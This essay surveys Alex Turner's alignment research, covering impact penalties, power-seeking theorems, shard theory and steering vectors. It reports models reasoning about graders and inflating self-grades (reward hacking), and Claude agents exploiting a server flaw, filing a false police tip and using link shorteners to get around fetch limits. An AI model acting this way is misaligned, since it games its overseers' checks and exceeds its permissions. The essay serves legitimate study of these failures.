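OpenAI, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that versions of several leading models reason during training about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it. Turner argues that, conversely, a model that writes about "reward" may use the word only to mean doing well.

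Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, come closer to his original definition. They showed that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of the real task, even in areas outside its training. Their experiment shows that training can have this effect but doesn't measure how often it does. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) fits Turner's account better. In that study, models lost the immediate incentive to inflate their own grades once the grades no longer determined their reward. The researchers warned that a model more aware of its situation might still inflate them, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

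AUP doesn't necessarily become useful again if models do pursue reward. A model that aims at its score would try to keep the penalty low, but it would also have a reason to look for ways around the penalty, as Demski and Armstrong feared. And once it believes that nobody is scoring it, the penalty gives it no reason to be careful.

### The theorems about power

Turner's change of mind about reward reached beyond AUP to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper that he and his co-authors called the first formal theory of the subject. They defined an agent's power in a state *s* as

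POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is an average over many reward functions. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

In a simplified case that illustrates the theorems, an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is being switched off, and each state gets a random reward from the same distribution. Being switched off is then best for only a quarter of the reward functions, so an optimal agent avoids it for the other three-quarters. The paper proves results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down.

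The proofs concern agents that are optimal for a given reward function, and Turner stopped believing that we can learn much about trained agents from them. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the formal work, but that his papers on power treat reward as the agent's goal. He also said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper because it might mislead people about what reinforcement learning produces. He doesn't say that the theorems are false, so this would be an unusual reason for a retraction.

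Someone who replied to the 2022 retrospective defended his work on power-seeking. This was apparently Victoria Krakovna, since the writer had also worked on impact measures and often pointed researchers at DeepMind to the power-seeking paper. She agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for making people less confused, and said she had moved on from them too. But she thought understanding power-seeking was useful, and asked why he wished he had stopped sooner.

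Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but asked Krakovna to imagine someone looking back and saying that alignment might not have been solved without it, which sounded unlikely to him. He later added that any research can be belittled this way, though he thought the criticism was fair here. Krakovna found it plausible that someone would say this. She thought other researchers might build on the formalism to design systems with limited or no incentive to seek power. The paper also helped persuade machine learning researchers that alignment is hard, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal essays.

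Her second argument looks weaker after what Turner wrote in 2024. The paper gives people a good reason to be persuaded only if its theorems apply to the systems they build, and Turner had come to doubt that they do.

### Side effects in language model agents

Turner also looked back on impact measures in October 2024. He had expected a longer path to AGI, through robots and agents trained by trial and error. AI had learned language instead, and worrying about a robot that breaks vases to clean the floor as fast as possible now seemed quaint to him. He found it hard to imagine that a robot controlled by something like a language model would know you wanted a clean room and still take the request so literally. It might break a vase because it failed to predict the effects of its own movements. He didn't discuss an agent that understands the request, foresees the problem and goes ahead anyway.

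Some agents in 2026 still behave rather like the robot with the vase. The coding agent that emptied a source file satisfied the wording of its instructions but not their obvious purpose.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of older gridworlds, including a box-pushing level much like Turner's Options. On that level, the two best models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, earned 41 and 42 points out of roughly 45. They got 35 and 34 on a hidden score that also counted side effects, so they evidently still caused some. On a level with an off-switch, another model scored well only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. The researchers withheld the goals from the models, which limits what we can conclude from these results about taking requests too literally. When they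 told one model the goal of a racing level, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but a different model reached 48 without being told.

Incidents on real websites are a better test of Turner's view. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
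- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

None of these looks much like an over-literal reading of a request. In the last two, the model got around a limit, which suggests disregard, although it may not have understood that the limit was meant to restrain it. Exploiting a software flaw is also hard to do by accident. The police form is harder to classify. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank.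 It may not have considered that a detective would read the message, or it may have treated the site as part of an exercise. Anthropic published few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, so the motives remain uncertain.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a closer analysis of the more serious incidents, which happened in security exercises that the models had been told were simulated. Anthropic blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers replayed the situation with clues that nobody had authorised its actions, so a mistake about permission probably explains a good part of its behaviour. Another model kept insisting that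 everything was simulated, and stronger hints that it was wrong made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Its misunderstanding looks more like an excuse for its behaviour than a cause, and a better understanding of language would not have fixed the problem.

An AUP penalty would do little about most of the October cases. It measures changes in what the agent can do, and a false tip wastes police time but leaves the agent's abilities almost unchanged. The link-shortening trick would go mostly unpenalized for the same reason that model-free AUP disabled its off-switch. An agent that could use the trick on its next step already counts as able to fetch the page, so using it barely changes the measure. AUP is better at catching an agent that takes control of a server, because that is a gain in power. But the penalty would be the same whether the agent broke into the server or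 its user lent it, since the agent gains the same ability either way. These cases were wrong mainly because the agent lacked permission, which the formula leaves out. AUP would work much better for the emptied source file, provided some of the auxiliary goals depend on what was in the file.

Turner wrote in 2024 that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for AGI, but that AUP might one day help train language model agents to check with people before taking a high-impact action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati reused the form of the AUP penalty to restrain language model agents.

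He also suggested that none of this might be needed, because people could ask an agent to check in and it would. Often that is probably enough, but a model that tries to get around limits on its tools may do the same with a request to check in.

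## What he turned to: shard theory and steering vectors

Shard theory grew out of a question that Quintin Pope brought to Turner in early 2022: why don't neuroscientists wirehead themselves? To wirehead is to stimulate your own reward centres directly, and neuroscientists know better than most people how to do it. Evolution can't have given humans a specific aversion to wireheading, because nobody could do it until recently. Our ancestors had psychoactive drugs, which are somewhat similar, but an inherited wariness of drugs would have had to carry over to a very different method. Pope and Turner looked for the answer in what people learn to care about during their lives. A neuroscientist who cares about her family and research has reasons not to wirehead, and an AI that acquired its motives in a similar way might also leave its reward signal alone.

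Within days, Turner had a gut feeling that Pope was broadly right. He noticed he had been pushing the thought away because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He decided that even a 5% chance of success justified publicising the idea quickly, though he would probably look a little silly.

The theory makes three claims about trained networks, among which Turner counts brains as well as language models:

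1. A network bases its behaviour on concepts it has formed during training, such as whether a sentence is about cars.
2. Training builds decision-making circuits that become active when particular concepts are active. These circuits are the shards.
3. The network's behaviour at any moment is the combined result of whichever shards are active.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner had become a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates this with friendship. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the teller's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke or to spend time with the friend. After enough of these experiences, the person has a friendship shard that favours such choices.

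Most of this learning happens while the friend is present, so the shard should be most active when the friend is in sight. Turner used this to explain why people tend to care more about those they can see. To predict whether someone will visit a friend tonight, he would ask whether they are tired or shy and how the last visit went, rather than try to calculate which evening best serves a fixed goal in life.

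AUP was meant to restrain a different kind of agent, one that picks whichever plan best serves a single goal. If an agent has many motives, concern for people can be one of them, and Turner argued that this concern need not be perfect. The stronger it is, the more human welfare counts in the agent's decisions. The designer's main job is then to find out which training produces strong motives of the right kind, and an impact formula helps little with that.

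The friendship example also suggests a reason for worry. If a motive is strongest in situations like the ones where the agent learned it, it may be weak in unfamiliar situations, and an AI powerful enough to transform society would create many of them.

### Objections to shard theory

To show how the theory might guide training, Turner described a way to train an AI to value diamonds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that this would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. He argued that to make it intelligent, designers would have to train it on tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks would build motives mostly unrelated to diamonds.

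This objection applies only partly to language models, because they learn a great deal from text before they go through reinforcement learning. But the late version of o3 looks like an example of what Soares feared, since its behaviour depended so heavily on its estimate of what a grader would reward.

A commenter on LessWrong had the impression that Turner and his associates were imagining much weaker optimisation than their critics were. The commenter found Turner's arguments sensible for a system trained like ChatGPT, by imitating text and then getting human feedback on each action, but not for an AI that keeps discovering useful information and building on it. This seems the more serious objection, since developers are trying to build the latter kind of system.

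The theory is also too informal to test easily. For instance, the o3 result doesn't count against it, because a defender can say that training gave the model a shard for pleasing graders. If the model had ignored the grader, a defender could just as easily have said that training gave it no such shard.

In October 2024 Turner still thought that shard theory was broadly correct, though he accepted part of this criticism. He wished he had set out his claims as a series of propositions, so that they would have been easier to criticise and his mistakes easier to spot. He also wished he had called shard theory a "frame", because the word "theory" had confused people. He hoped to supervise work on a formal version. He thought the theory fit chatbots less naturally than people or small agents, since it isn't obvious what the shards of a model like Gemini Pro would be. He and Pope had never got far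 into the parts that interested him most, because explaining the basic intuitions took more work than they expected.

At the end of 2022 he switched to experiments because AI was moving quickly, he wanted to make a concrete difference, and he had grown tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. Turner remembers Critch advising him to do something others didn't know how to do, and to bring up shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

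### The cheese vector

In January 2023 Turner found something of that sort. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector, a researcher:

1. runs the network on two contrasting inputs, such as the words "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at a chosen layer;
2. subtracts one list from the other, which leaves a list of differences;
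3. adds a multiple of those differences at the same layer whenever the network runs on something new.

In an invented example with only two activations, "Love" produces (3, 1) and "Hate" produces (−1, 1), so the steering vector is the difference, (4, 0). A new sentence produces (0, 2). If the researcher adds half the vector, the network continues from (2, 2). The second number stays the same because it was the same for both words. A larger multiple has a stronger effect, but one that is too large disrupts everything else the network is doing. Steering does not change the network's weights, the numbers learned in training.

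Turner first tried this on a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network learned to head for that corner as well as for cheese. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the two tendencies pulled the mouse in different directions. Turner regarded the attraction to cheese as a shard and wanted to weaken it.

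Turner ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". When he subtracted this vector on later runs, the mouse ignored the cheese and went towards the right side of the maze. He and his team, which included Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, also found a vector that sent the mouse to the top right corner when they added it.

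A group of activations about halfway through the network formed a rough map of the maze, and changing these gave the team finer control. Setting one of them to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze, even with no cheese there, so the team had in effect moved the mouse's target without retraining the network.

Turner considers the maze experiments strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. They are good evidence that the maze network did, but its training had rewarded two goals that always coincided, which made it unusually likely to learn both. It was also far simpler than a language model. The LessWrong commenter was worried about much more capable systems, and the maze experiments can't settle whether that worry is justified.

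### From mazes to language models

Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60% probability that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his team then tried it on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and called the method Activation Addition. In one demonstration, they prompted the model with "I hate you because". The unmodified model continued with an insult, but when they added a "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it called the person beautiful.

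They later tested the method on the larger models LLaMA-3 and OPT. It achieved the best results reported until then on two tasks, turning negative text positive and making text less toxic. It also largely preserved the models' performance on unrelated tasks. A single pair of prompts was enough to make a vector, whereas fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, needs many more examples and further training.

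Turner did not invent the idea, and has said he may have rediscovered it. In 2016 researchers added a "smile vector" to an image generator to make faces smile more broadly, and Subramani and colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022 for work on GPT-2. In 2023, at about the same time as Turner's team, another team showed that adding a "truth vector" could make a language model's answers more truthful. But Turner did a lot to popularise the technique, and dozens of papers followed.

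In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a vector for refusal by averaging the difference between a model's activations when it refused requests and when it complied. Adding the vector made the model refuse far more often, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The same year Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened the activation pattern for the bridge. Turner pointed to it as confirmation of his prediction, and the 60% looks good as a forecast about research.

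### The Gemini setback

At Google DeepMind, Turner hoped to use steering to make models more truthful in general. He thought of truthfulness as one of several modes a model has learned, which some situations may activate only weakly. A steering vector might activate it more strongly.

He and Mark Kurzeja used BiDPO, a method that trains the vector instead of calculating it by subtraction. Adding the vector should make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and subtracting it should do the reverse. They trained the vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They compared the method with putting the same questions and answers in the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

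| Method | TruthfulQA score, early Gemini 1.5 Flash | TruthfulQA score, updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the early model, the vector did nearly as well as LoRA with a tiny fraction of the extra parameters. Training the vector for one step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.5 percentage points and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only one point.

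With the vector, the updated model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than the early one had, so steering still worked there. But the updated model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, and Turner and Kurzeja realised that the early version had been unusually bad at it. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one given a written instruction. Training on a single question no longer produced a statistically significant gain.

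Some of the early success was also the result of an error. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer, steering had seemed to raise one score from 25% to 56%, but someone had reversed the labels for correct and incorrect answers. Turner and Kurzeja also came to regard the multiple-choice versions of both tests as low quality. The vector may have only helped the model recognise patterns in TruthfulQA's questions.

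Turner published the result in January 2025. He wrote that he had felt himself straining to explain it away. He then admitted that he had been wrong to be excited about this line of research and that "Ryan Greenblatt was more right than I was". Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had bet against him. Turner called the result slight evidence against shard theory and against his own understanding of how models work.

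"Slight" seems like the right word. If models have a truthful mode, a prompt full of correct answers may activate it as well as a vector does, and the flawed tests make it hard to say what either method changed. The result is worse for the practical case that Critch had advised Turner to build. Steering was supposed to show that shard theory let Turner do things others couldn't, but on the updated Gemini anyone could do better with a long prompt.

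### How steering has fared elsewhere

Prompting also beat steering vectors on AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in 2025. The researchers tried to make Google's small Gemma models include a given concept in their answers, then scored whether each answer included the concept, still followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Simple steering vectors, made by subtracting average activations, did much worse. Researchers have since trained better vectors that narrowed but did not close the gap on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

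Results on one model also don't reliably predict results on another. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, while the original studies had used only a handful of models. The effects varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement. Two of the three methods insert activations in a similar way to Activation Addition, which was not itself tested.

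Even when steering works, it may have side effects. In 2025 tests on small open models, steering for one purpose often disturbed other behaviour. For example, vectors meant to reduce hallucination could shift a model's political views.

These comparisons mostly concern models that try to do what the prompt asks. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that steering could matter more for a deceptive model, because such a model might ignore an instruction to be honest, and changing its activations doesn't rely on it following instructions. But the usual methods need many examples of both good and bad behaviour, and a model that rarely misbehaves may not supply enough bad ones. The post therefore studies vectors trained on a single example.

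Researchers have also begun to steer models during training. In preventative steering, they add a vector for an unwanted trait while the model learns from data that might otherwise instil it, then remove the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the model less towards learning it. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* extends the method to teaching a model new facts and tests how it affects training on harmless data. A long prompt at the time of use cannot replace this method, because the aim is to change what the model learns.

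### Later work and departure from Google

Turner's own research moved on to training. In 2024 he supervised work on gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Developers could, for instance, confine knowledge of virology to one region and then delete that region. From late 2024 to September 2025 he worked at Google DeepMind on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond as it would without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's stated opinion or text designed to get around its safeguards. The training target is the model's own response to the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to write new answers. The method made Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models more robust to such cues.

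He left Google DeepMind in 2026, after Google signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI with no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his months of trying to stop the deal, including a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. He also argued that the deal was unsafe because, on a classified military network, no trained staff would by default read the model's reasoning for signs of deception. When he wrote the essay, he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

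When Turner finished his doctorate in 2022, he described himself as relatively optimistic about alignment. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on October 23, 2026, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and called for slowing the largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).
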